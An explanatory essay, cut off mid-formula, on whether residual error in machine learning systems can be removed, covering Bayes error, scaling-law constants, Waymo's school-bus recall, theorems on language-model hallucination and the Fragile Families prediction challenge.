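# Residual error in machine learning systems: whether it can be removed and when it is acceptable

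## What residual error is, and three reasons it can persist

Machine learning systems learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, and they usually keep making some mistakes after their developers have corrected them many times. In November 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, finished updating the software on 3,067 driverless cars to stop them from driving past school buses with flashing red lights, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A year later NHTSA opened a new inquiry because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

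Residual error is the error a system still makes after the training and correction done so far. It may or may not be removable. An error floor is a level below which error cannot fall under stated conditions, such as a given set of inputs, set of labels (the recorded right answers from which the system learns), method or budget. A floor for a car that has only cameras need not be a floor for a car that also has radar, so the claim that a system has "hit its floor" is incomplete unless it specifies what is held fixed. Anyone with enough test cases can estimate residual error, but calling it a floor requires an argument that it cannot fall further under the stated conditions.

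### Error rate and loss

A system's error rate is the share of cases it gets wrong. For classifiers, which sort cases into classes, *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) defines it as the expected frequency of mistakes on future data. A good score on its training examples therefore doesn't establish that a classifier has a low error rate.

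Loss is the number that training tries to reduce, and for classifiers and language models it is usually cross-entropy. The system assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the loss for each case is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the right answer. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, about 0.11 if it was 0.90, 0.69 if it was 0.50, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. Cross-entropy is the average of these losses, measured in nats. Two programs that give identical answers have identical error rates, but if one of them is far more confident in its wrong answers, its loss will be much higher.

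Even the best possible predictor may err. Take a yes-or-no question and let p be the probability that the answer is yes, given everything in the input. The best guess is whichever answer is likelier, and that guess is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p), the smaller of the two numbers. The average over all cases is the Bayes error:

Bayes error = average of min(p, 1 − p)

The Bayes error is the lowest error any classifier can achieve (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022, *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*). In a two-class problem, it is zero when the inputs separate the classes completely.

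Suppose p is 0.90 in half the cases and 0.98 in the other half. A predictor that knows these probabilities always answers yes.

| Cases | p | Error rate of the best predictor | Its loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.90 | 10% | 0.325 |
| Other half | 0.98 | 2% | 0.098 |
| All | | 6% | 0.21 |

The error floor here is 6% and the loss floor is about 0.21 nats. No fixed rule converts one into the other. If p were 0.94 in every case, the error floor would still be 6%, but the loss floor would rise to about 0.23 nats.

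The same arithmetic shows that loss can fall while the error rate stays the same, which is a problem for anyone who tracks progress by loss. In the mixed cases, a cruder predictor that doesn't distinguish the two halves and gives 94% to "yes" every time errs 6% of the time, like the best one, and its loss is about 0.23 nats. Training it to distinguish the halves would lower the loss by roughly 0.015 nats but leave the error rate at 6%.

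In language, the floor on loss can be above zero even when the floor on errors is zero. Majumdar (2026) points out in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* that many different programs satisfy the same specification, since they can differ in variable names, formatting or approach. A model cannot predict with certainty which of them a particular programmer typed, so its loss on that programmer's exact text stays above zero, even though every program it writes might work.

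### Chance and ignorance

Of the cruder predictor's loss, 0.21 nats come from chance and 0.015 from ignorance. Statisticians call uncertainty from chance aleatoric and uncertainty from ignorance epistemic. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) gives the general version of this split for a model that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). The model's cross-entropy is the sum of two parts. The first is the loss of a predictor that knows the true probabilities, which is the same for every model. The second is the extra loss from any difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones.

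A model can be calibrated and still lack information that would improve its predictions. A predictor is calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time, and the 94% predictor above is perfectly calibrated. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give a more extreme case: a language model that ignores the context and always predicts each token at its overall frequency is fully calibrated, even though it has learned nothing but those frequencies.

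Agreement among models doesn't prove that they have learned everything they can from the data, either. One way to look for gaps in what models have learned is to train several and see where their predictions differ, since models without such gaps should agree. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that this method finds only some of the gaps, because mistakes that all the models share produce no disagreement. In their measurements, the share it finds grows as models get larger, but a group of models can still agree on a wrong answer.

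What counts as chance also depends on the inputs. In the worked example, a further measurement that settled every case in the p = 0.90 half would lower the error floor from 6% to 1%. Yan and Rahal's main point in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2025) is that statements about "irreducible" error hold only for a particular set of information. They note that it is easier to predict how someone will vote at the next election than three elections from now, even though the voter and the method are the same. They also argue that it is impossible to know whether all the reducible error has been removed. That seems right for people's lives, where nobody can list what might one day be measurable. It is less convincing where someone built the randomness in, as with a well-shuffled deck, where we already know the odds of guessing the colour of the top card.

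Attempts to measure a floor can go wrong for this reason. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of photographs that its makers found by searching the web for each class name and then shrank to 32 by 32 pixels. Another group later showed each shrunken test picture to about 50 people, which gives an estimate of p for every picture and so an estimate of the Bayes error. Ishida and colleagues took results of this sort to suggest that recent networks may have reached the floor, or were about to. Ushio and colleagues, working with a two-class version of the collection, found that the estimated floor was higher than the error of a real network, which got only 0.05% of the test pictures wrong. No predictor can beat a true Bayes error in the long run. The likely explanation is that people looking at the tiny pictures were less sure than the original labels warranted, so the estimate measured their uncertainty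 rather than the limit for a machine.

### The constant in a scaling law

Much of the evidence about floors in language models comes from scaling laws, fitted formulas for how loss falls as model size, data or computing power grows. A common form, often called the Chinchilla law after a language model from DeepMind, is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss. N is the model's size, counted in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. D is the amount of training data, usually counted in tokens. A, B, a and b are positive constants that researchers fit to measured losses. The term A/N^a is the loss from having a model too small to represent the patterns in the data, and B/D^b is the loss from seeing too few examples. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow, leaving E, the irreducible loss.

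Majumdar identifies E with the uncertainty in the output once the input is known, which is the chance part of the split above. (Majumdar also derives a variant in which only the larger of the two shrinking terms counts, so the scarcer resource determines the loss. The additive form is then the special case where model size and data are in balance.) The identification is natural, but E includes any loss the fit does not assign to size or data, including loss from any fault of the method that stays the same at every scale. E also depends on the kind of text and the amount of context. Because E is a loss and not an error rate, a positive E does not by itself mean that a system must give wrong answers. E is also always an extrapolation, since nobody has trained a model of unlimited size. The section on scaling-law fits covers how far to trust the fitted values.

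### The correction loop and the counting of nines

Scaling laws describe what happens when developers add resources. Systems in use also improve through the correction loop, in which developers deploy a system, observe its failures, fix them and deploy it again.

Waymo's filing on the school buses gives dates for one turn of the loop. On 22 September 2025 the company's monitoring picked up a car that had slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then gone on before the bus retracted its stop arm. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events traced it to a software release dated 20 August, which had changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. A car waiting at a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule,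 and all the affected cars had it by 17 November. The repair was complete eight weeks after the earliest known event, which is quick, but an earlier update had introduced the fault, so the loop can add errors as well as remove them.

A fix can also remove one cause of an error and leave another that produces the same error. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped correctly for a school bus that was picking up children. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then asked a remote worker in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered no, and the car drove past. The November fix concerned how the car balanced waiting against getting out of the way, not wrong answers from remote workers. Waymo says it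 has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, as St-Pierre reported in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026), so later fixes may have worked better.

Engineers often count reliability in nines. A system that succeeds 99% of the time has two nines, one that succeeds 99.9% of the time has three, and each additional nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. The predictor in the worked example, stuck at 94%, cannot reach two nines with its current inputs. The correction loop slows down as reliability improves because there are fewer failures to study. Ten thousand cases yield about a hundred failures at 99% reliability and about one at 99.99%.

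A count of nines means little unless the cases are defined. Waymo's filing lists 12 citations for the school-bus fault between 25 September and 14 November 2025. When NHTSA opened its original investigation that October, it put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week. That is very roughly one citation per million miles, or a great many nines if each mile counts as a case. A parent would want to know the failure rate per stopped school bus that a car met, which must have been far higher.

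### Three reasons for persistence

Residual error can persist after correction because the inputs do not determine the answer, because the labels or the method are faulty, or because the remaining failures are too rare to find. The next three sections each cover one of these reasons.

Medical images are a standard example of inputs that don't contain enough information to determine the right label. Ishida and colleagues note that these images tend to have a higher Bayes error than everyday photographs, since even trained staff can disagree about the label. Majumdar calls the missing information latent context and distinguishes information that someone could supply, such as another test or a clearer specification, from information that has no settled value, such as a reader's taste in stories. More training data of the same kind doesn't help in either case.

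Faulty labels and methods can produce error that looks impossible to remove. If annotators have mislabelled 3% of the pictures in a test, a perfect classifier will score about 97%, and improving the classifier cannot legitimately raise that score. Yan and Rahal divide prediction error into four parts: badly measured inputs, badly measured outcomes, a model that does not match the true relationship, and chance. Only the part due to chance can never be removed. A team can reduce the error from badly measured inputs only if it is able to improve its measurements, for example by buying better cameras.

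A rare failure can persist because no one has yet encountered the situation or thought to test for it, even if the input is clear and the right answer would be obvious to anyone. A failure mode is a kind of situation in which a system errs. Entering a closed freeway lane is one, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another, in which a Waymo car on a faster road might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. Waymo filed that report in May 2026, ten months after its cars had passed 100 million miles of driving.

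How the error changes over time depends on why it persists. If the inputs are inadequate, error falls to some level and stays there however much data or correction the developers add. If the labels or methods are faulty, error also levels off, but it starts to fall again once somebody fixes them. If the remaining errors are rare failures, error never quite levels off, and each improvement takes more searching than the last. These patterns can look the same over a short stretch of a curve, and a single system can have several of these problems at once. The school-bus violations of September 2025 came from a faulty method, and the one in January 2026 apparently came from a person's wrong answer. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the rest.

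## The view that the task itself sets a floor

Three mathematical arguments support the view that the task itself makes some error impossible to remove. They concern answers that the input does not determine, facts too rare to learn, and questions that no computer program can always answer correctly. The disagreement is mostly about what the proofs imply for a system in use, which depends on the proofs' assumptions.

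### Answers the input does not determine

Majumdar uses information theory to measure how far an input falls short. Let X be the input, such as a prompt, and Y the right output. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone sees the input, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty left afterwards. The difference is the mutual information I(X;Y), the amount that the input reveals about the output. Majumdar defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of the original uncertainty that the input removes:

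R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

The ceiling is 1 if the input settles the output completely and 0 if it is no help at all.

The proof that no model can exceed this ceiling is short. A model turns the input X into an internal representation T, then produces its output Ŷ from T. It never sees the right answer, so whatever it learns about the case in hand has to come through X. According to a standard theorem, the data processing inequality, processing a signal can lose information about its source but cannot add any. Hence

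I(Ŷ;Y) ≤ I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

and dividing by H(Y) gives the result. The model's size, design and training data appear nowhere in the proof, so improving them cannot raise the ceiling.

The ceiling, R*, is the fraction of uncertainty that the input removes, not the highest possible success rate. In the earlier yes-or-no example, with p = 0.90 in half the cases and 0.98 in the other half, the best predictor is right 94% of the time. The uncertainty is 0.227 nats without the input and 0.212 nats with it, so R* is about 0.07. The input removes only 7% of the uncertainty because "yes" is already a good guess without it.

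Majumdar also derives a lower bound on the failure rate itself: the number of bits needed to specify an acceptable output, divided by the number of bits the model emits, minus R*. This bound is informative when outputs vary enormously and few of them are acceptable. In the yes-or-no example it is negative and therefore uninformative, and Majumdar notes that the same happens whenever the output is nearly predictable.

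The gap between R* and 1 has two parts:

1 − R* = δr + δu

In Majumdar's account, the resolvable gap, δr, corresponds to latent context that someone could supply, and the subjective gap, δu, corresponds to latent context that has no settled value. Majumdar sorts tasks into three classes according to which of these gaps they have.

| Class of task | Resolvable gap | Subjective gap | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
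| Fully verifiable | No | No | Arithmetic, formal proofs, code with a complete specification |
| Ideally verifiable | Yes | No | Factual questions, medical diagnosis, code with an ambiguous specification |
| Unverifiable | Possibly | Yes | Creative writing, open-ended advice |

Extra context raises the ceiling in proportion to the information it adds about the answer, but never by more than the resolvable gap. In the yes-or-no example, a measurement that settled every case in the p = 0.90 half would raise R* from 0.07 to 0.78. For ideally verifiable tasks, Majumdar calls the path to perfect reliability "an engineering problem".

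The case for a permanent floor rests on the subjective gap, which is the weakest part of the theory. Majumdar counts a user's style preferences as obtainable information but readers' aesthetic judgements as unobtainable, yet a system could learn much about taste by asking its user a few questions. The two gaps also account for all the error only if the input and all the missing context together determine the output. Otherwise, the randomness of a fair die would have to count as "subjective". Where several outputs are equally good, failing to match one person's choice is hardly an error.

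Majumdar looks for signs of these ceilings in public benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, by checking how high the top score is and how closely the five best scores bunch together. On the mathematics benchmarks where scores bunched, the top score was close to perfect. Most writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum, and scores bunched on all but one. Scores also bunched well below the maximum on Natural Questions and QuAC, two question-answering benchmarks with ambiguous questions.

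The pattern fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. Bunching shows that the leading models are about equally good, as one would expect of models trained in similar ways on similar text, whether or not a ceiling exists. A low top score on a writing test may also reflect how the graders mark.

R* limits deployed systems as much as base models, provided that X includes everything the system can look up or ask for. A system can still lower the error rate of its answers by declining hard cases. In the yes-or-no example, a system that answered only the p = 0.98 half would get 2% of its answers wrong instead of 6%. The larger difficulty is measuring R* on a real task. Majumdar acknowledges that it is not directly observable and that estimating it from a limited sample is an open problem. The argument shows that a floor exists for given inputs, but not how high it is.

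### Facts too rare to learn

The argument from rare facts does produce a number. It applies to language models. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining, and then refine it in post-training. Kalai and Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a base model which predicts text well should produce some hallucinations, or plausible falsehoods, even if everything in its training data is true. With two colleagues, they extended the proof to models that answer questions and may decline to answer, first in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) and then in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*.

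The standard example for this view is a birthday. Nothing else about a person reveals the date, so a model that hasn't seen it must guess. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

How often this should happen depends on how many birthdays the training data left out, which can be estimated with a method that goes back to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds, and 50 of them belong to species that appear in the notebook only once. If we cover any one record and look for its species elsewhere in the notebook, the search fails for exactly those 50 records, or 5% of the total. The next bird is in much the same position as a covered record, so the chance that it belongs to a new species is about 5%. The share of records whose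 species appears only once therefore estimates the total probability of all unseen species, which statisticians call the missing mass. The guarantee in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) implies that with a million records, the estimate will be within 0.6 percentage points of the truth 99% of the time.

For language models, the corresponding quantity is the singleton rate, the share of facts in the training data that appear there exactly once. Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthdays appear only once. The singleton rate is 20%. If new questions about birthdays come up in the same proportions as the statements did, about 20% will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A base model will still answer with a date, because it imitates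 text in which such questions get a date, and it will be right one time in 365. It will get about 20% of birthday questions wrong. These errors mainly concern people who are missing from the data, and the people who appear once are counted only to estimate the share of questions about those missing people.

The theorem in Kalai and colleagues' *Nature* paper makes this precise. With probability of at least 99%,

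error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here W is the number of wrong answers available (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. In the example, the W term subtracts about 0.5 percentage points and the N term about 1.5, so a perfectly calibrated base model must get at least 18% of the questions wrong. The N term grows as the training set shrinks. With one million statements instead of 100 million, the guaranteed minimum drops to about 8%, and with 10,000 it disappears. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that memorises what it has seen and guesses evenly otherwise. With 100 million statements, its error rate would be at most about 20%, so their lower bound is close to the best possible.

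The proof starts by turning the language model into a classifier. The classifier judges an equal mix of true statements from the training distribution and random false ones, and accepts any statement to which the model gives a probability above a threshold. Kalai and colleagues show that the model generates errors at least about twice as often as this classifier misclassifies statements. If the classifier accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement enough probability to produce it fairly often. If it rejects a true one, a calibrated model must have put the corresponding probability on other low-ranked statements, which are mostly false.

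The rest of the proof concerns the facts that the model has not seen. The model's output cannot depend on them, so the proof can treat the unseen birthdays as if they were chosen at random after training. The classifier is then wrong half the time on those birthdays, which contributes half the missing mass to its error rate. Doubling this contribution gives the whole missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

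The proof applies only to facts that follow no pattern. A model can work out a sum it has never seen, so the theorem doesn't apply to arithmetic. The proof also assumes that questions come up in the same proportions as in the training data. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and say error rates may be even higher when it fails. That is plausible for a user who asks about neighbours and coworkers, but if most users ask about celebrities, the error rate could well be lower.

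Even where these conditions hold, the bound is only a minimum. Country capitals appear many times in any large collection of text, so their singleton rate is about zero and the theorem gives no useful bound. Models also rarely get them wrong in practice. References to books and articles should also have a low singleton rate, because authors and publishers list them in many places, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model is at fault, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. If so, the method sets this floor, and a database would remove it.

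Calibration is the assumption that matters most for systems in use. The term δ is the difference between how often the model's output and real text fall above the classifier's cut-off. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because if the two rates differed, rescaling the probabilities above the cut-off would reduce the loss. Post-training optimises for other objectives and can make the rates diverge. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse after it.

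A system that doesn't have to be calibrated can avoid hallucination altogether. Kalai and colleagues describe one that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucinations "are inevitable only for base models". Such a system would be of little use to most people, but it proves that the singleton rate does not set a minimum error rate for deployed systems. Search can also prevent some hallucinations, since a system that can find an obituary doesn't need to have memorised it. But search can't find a birthday that nobody has published, so the system must still guess or abstain. In the Nature paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that finished products still guess partly because the usual tests reward guessing, and they propose a different way of scoring.

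Das and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Innovation* that giving up calibration alone is not enough to prevent hallucination. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements that are not in its training data. If the training data are all true, a model must innovate to hallucinate. Das and Srivastava prove that, under two assumptions, a model that innovates will almost always hallucinate. The assumptions are that true statements are a tiny fraction of all possible statements and that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.

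The result follows almost directly from these assumptions. If at most one unseen statement in a million is true and the model cannot tell which, nearly every new statement it produces will be false. In this case, the theorem implies that, with 99% probability, at least 99.99% of the model's new output is hallucination. More training data doesn't help so long as the model keeps producing new statements. Within this framework, a model can avoid hallucination completely only if it never produces anything that was not in its training data.

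Das and Srivastava tested the idea on simple models that choose each word by looking at the previous few. They trained these models on 2,350 customer reviews, then judged by hand whether each of about 900 generated texts could be a review. Four language models also judged the texts. For every judge, the hallucination rate closely followed the innovation rate. But models that splice short runs of words together tend to produce nonsense when they produce anything new, so the test provides little evidence about larger models, and Das and Srivastava leave open whether the relationship holds for those.

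The argument depends mostly on the assumption that all unseen statements look alike. That is reasonable for birthdays but false for arithmetic, grammar or anything else with a pattern to learn, where a model can use the pattern to produce new statements that are likely to be true. Their framework also leaves out questions from users and any feedback on whether an output was correct. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback might allow a model to keep innovating while hallucinating less, which is the aim of the correction loop.

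Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas found a related trade-off in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), without assuming calibration. For a broad class of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output. They do not derive a rate of hallucination as Kalai and Vempala do, but their result helps explain why a system that never errs may be so limited, since it can avoid errors by repeating a small part of what it could produce.

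### Questions no program can always answer

The most sweeping argument comes from the theory of computation, and Xu and colleagues brought it to language models in 2024. It uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) sets it out as a table with a row for each model and a column for each input. Every language model is a computer program, and one can list all programs in order, so the table has a place for every model that anyone could ever build. A small corner of it might look like this:

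| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Model 2 | No | No | Yes |
| Model 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Right answer | No | Yes | No |

The bottom row reverses each answer on the diagonal. Model 1 answers yes to question 1, so the right answer is no, and so on down the list. Every model is then wrong at least once. To make every model wrong infinitely often, one returns to the start of the list repeatedly, reversing the answer of model 1, then of models 1 and 2, then of models 1, 2 and 3, with a new question for each reversal. More training cannot help, because the improved model is also on the list.

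*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes from this that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional", but that doesn't follow. The proof deliberately constructs a set of right answers that no model can fully match. It gives no reason to think that the capital of France or the dose of a drug belongs to such a set. A model could also be wrong on infinitely many inputs and still be right on nearly all the questions that people ask.

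*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) raises a similar objection to Xu and colleagues' argument, that any model can fail in a world designed to contradict it. It also notes that the argument needs an infinite set of inputs. A real system accepts inputs only up to some maximum length, so the number of possible inputs is finite, though astronomically large. In principle, a long enough list of questions and answers could cover them all.

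The argument is stronger when it uses a question that somebody might want to ask, such as whether a given computer program will ever stop running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. Any program that always answers yes or no must therefore be wrong about infinitely many cases. If it were wrong about only a finite number, someone could add a list of corrections and get the perfect program that Turing proved impossible. A correction loop that fixes one failure at a time can never finish for this question.

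Even here, the floor exists only if the system is forced to answer. A cautious system could run the program for an hour, reply "it stops" if it does, and otherwise reply "I don't know". It would never be wrong. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) therefore focuses on coverage, meaning how large a class of inputs a system can answer with a guarantee of being right. Coverage matters because a system that always abstains is useless. The computability result limits how far this class can be extended, but it does not require the system to give any false answers.

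Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) give the most direct reply in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They accept the diagonal argument and prove a slightly stronger version, in which there is a single set of right answers that every model gets wrong on infinitely many inputs. They also prove that, whatever the right answers are and however often each input comes up, a model can be trained so that its probability of error is as close to zero as desired, given enough correct data.

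The two theorems are compatible because an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny total probability. Suppose a system receives the number 1 half the time, 2 a quarter of the time, 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. If it is wrong about every number above 20, it is wrong about infinitely many inputs, but together they come up less than once in a million. Suzuki and colleagues compare this with data compression, where engineers routinely accept errors on a large set of messages if the set's total probability is small. They conclude that if a system's hallucinations are a practical problem, the cause must lie in its data or algorithm, not in the diagonal argument.

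Proponents of this view admit that whether residual errors are acceptable depends on the application. A system that answered a billion questions a day would still make a thousand errors a day at a failure rate of one in a million. A low average error rate also does not protect against someone who searches for the inputs on which a system fails.

Their proof also gives very little help in building such a system. It uses a "rote memoriser", which stores every question and answer in its training data and returns an empty reply to anything else. This works because very long inputs are rare, and with enough data the memoriser will have seen nearly all the shorter ones. But the amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the input. A short question barely fits in 20 characters, and 26 letters and a space can form more than 10^28 strings of that length.

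Suzuki and colleagues show that no other method can do much better in the worst case unless it assumes something about the structure of language or of the right answers. They therefore recommend making such assumptions, as every practical language model does when it learns patterns that carry over from one sentence to another. For facts with no pattern, the memoriser has the same problem that the base model has with birthdays, because any realistic amount of data leaves out much of what people might ask.

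## The view that apparent floors fall when inputs and labels improve

The proofs about missing information and rare facts assume that the inputs and the right answers are fixed, but people who build systems can often change both. On this view, error called "irreducible" is usually irreducible only with what we currently measure. If builders add a sensor, ask another question or correct a wrong label, an error rate that had stopped falling may start to fall again.

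### Which parts of an error someone could remove

Yan and Rahal's division of error into four parts is the most general version of this view. Write f(x; y) for the prediction that a model makes from inputs x after learning from recorded outcomes y, and f* for the true relationship between perfect inputs and the outcome. Yan and Rahal start from the current prediction and replace one imperfect ingredient at a time:

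true outcome = current prediction + gain from better inputs + gain from better outcome records + gain from a better model + ε

The last term, ε, is chance. Take an invented pupil whose grade average a model puts at 2.7 and who in fact gets 1.8.

| What the prediction uses | In symbols | Grade | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's data and model | f(x observed; y observed) | 2.7 | |
| Perfect inputs | f(x true; y observed) | 2.2 | −0.5 |
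| Perfect outcome records as well | f(x true; y true) | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| The true relationship as well | f*(x true) | 1.9 | −0.2 |
| What happened | f*(x true) + ε | 1.8 | −0.1 |

The first three changes, 0.8 of the 0.9 grade points, are the part that Yan and Rahal consider removable in theory.

The sum works whatever the numbers are, because each row starts where the one above it stopped, so it gives no evidence that the removable part is large. The sizes of the gains also depend on the order of the replacements. Nobody can fill in the table for a real pupil, since the perfect inputs come from what Yan and Rahal call a "possibly uncountable, infinite collection of features in the universe". This also means that no failed prediction could count against the view, because one can always blame something that nobody has measured yet. Yan and Rahal do allow that some outcomes may be random and some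 data impossible to collect.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes the textbook idea that uncertainty from ignorance is whatever disappears with more training data. Some of it does, but some disappears only with data from a different source. For example, if a thermometer always reads two degrees too high, a million more readings from it won't reveal the fault, but one reading from a second thermometer might. A team whose error levels off as it collects more of the same data has therefore learned little about whether a new instrument would reduce it.

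### Predicting how lives turn out

The best-documented dispute of this kind concerns the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict what would happen to children and their families. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the design. The data covered 4,242 families who had a child in a large US city around 2000, with 12,942 variables for each family from the child's birth to age 9. Sources included interviews with parents, teachers and the children, psychological tests, and observations of the home. Contestants predicted six outcomes at age 15, such as the child's grades and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers released the outcomes for half the families and kept the rest for scoring.

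The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams and scored them by R², which is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect prediction. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At an R² of 0.2, the typical (root-mean-square) error is only about 11% smaller than the error from always guessing the average. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well as the winners and better than many other entries. Three of its variables described the mother at the birth, and the fourth was an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

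The teams used very different methods, yet their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. This is consistent with a floor, but it could also result from shared mistakes, because all the teams trained their models on data from the same couple of thousand families.

To find out what the models had missed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, went back to 40 of the families and carried out 114 interviews. They deliberately chose many children whose grades had turned out far above or below the best model's prediction, and the main interviewer did not know which children these were. They divide the expected squared error in two:

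expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is how much outcomes vary among children who would have identical values on all 12,942 variables. Learning error is the squared distance between the model's prediction for these children and their true average outcome.

Some of what the interviewers heard could not have been in the data. Bella (the names are pseudonyms) had a happy childhood, but her father died after the last survey that contestants could use, and she later dropped out of school. Charles's predicted grade average was 3.15, but he reported 1.75 for a term in which he attended online school from the basement and often played video games. In other cases, a survey could have captured the missing fact. An elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning, and Lola did much better than predicted. Hennessey said in the survey at age 9 that she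 was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. She and her mother had physical fights, and her mother sometimes called the police, but that answer hardly distinguished her from a child with an ordinary distant parent. Hennessey's grade average was 1.25, against a prediction of 2.71.

Lundberg and colleagues count all four cases as irreducible because they hold the survey and the prediction date fixed. They write that irreducible error falls only "by changing the task". Yan and Rahal would call the errors for Lola and Hennessey removable, so much of the dispute is about what counts as irreducible. Yan and Rahal object that these outcomes are hard to predict from what is currently measurable, which is close to what Lundberg and colleagues' definition already implies.

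Researchers disagree about how much accuracy would improve with better measurement. Yan and Rahal say that work with administrative records and children's autobiographical essays is beginning to allow high accuracy. Lundberg and colleagues expect low accuracy to remain normal, at least for predictions from long-running surveys. In their interviews, they found no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions, because the missing fact was different for each child. Extra questions also make learning harder. A model with 1,000 variables and every pairwise interaction has 500,500 numbers to estimate, and the contestants had grades for only 2,121 children. More variables can therefore lower irreducible error while raising learning error, unless the number of children grows too. Records held by governments and companies cover far more people but may contain less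 relevant information. Lundberg and colleagues regard this as an open empirical question.

The interviews can't show how large each part is. A father's death easily explains bad grades in hindsight, but another child in Bella's position might have kept up. Her case is still a problem for the optimistic view. A survey at 14 would have recorded the death and probably improved the forecast of her grades at 15, but that is a different prediction problem, and success at it would not refute a floor on forecasts made at 9. The later forecast would also come too late for anyone who wanted to use it to help her between those ages.

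### Hurricane forecasts and the limit on weather prediction

Weather forecasting has the best record of reducing error below a familiar level. Google DeepMind's hurricane model, which appeared in *Nature* in August 2026, makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). The old three-day error was therefore not a limit set by the atmosphere. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist, found in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) that up to 6 September the model's forecasts of storms' paths had beaten the US National Hurricane Center's official ones by as much as 30% at five days.

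The advance came with a new model rather than a new kind of satellite, so most of the error it removed was presumably learning error in Lundberg and colleagues' sense. It shows that forecasters had not reached the floor, but not that the floor moved.

There are theoretical reasons to think that weather forecasting has an error floor. In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that small errors in measuring the atmosphere grow into larger ones, and that the smallest errors grow fastest. Suppose that removing errors at one scale extends the useful forecast by four days, removing them at half that scale adds two more, and each further halving of the scale adds half as many days as the last. However precise the instruments become, the total never exceeds eight days. These numbers are only an illustration, and the usual estimate of the limit for day-to-day weather is about two weeks. A three-day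 forecast is well inside that limit, so better models and instruments still have plenty of room to improve it. But if Lorenz was right, better measurement has sharply diminishing returns, and new inputs will not always help forecasts that look far enough ahead.

Yan and Rahal open their article with Laplace's claim that nothing would be uncertain to an intellect that knew every force and position in the universe. Physicists have since described theoretical systems whose future even such an intellect could not know, according to Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025). These systems do not settle whether any real forecasting problem is unpredictable in the same way.

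### How wrong labels create false floors

Labels are a more mundane source of apparent floors, and here the view is on much firmer ground. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula for what happens when the people who check answers make mistakes:

r = sθ + α(1 − θ)

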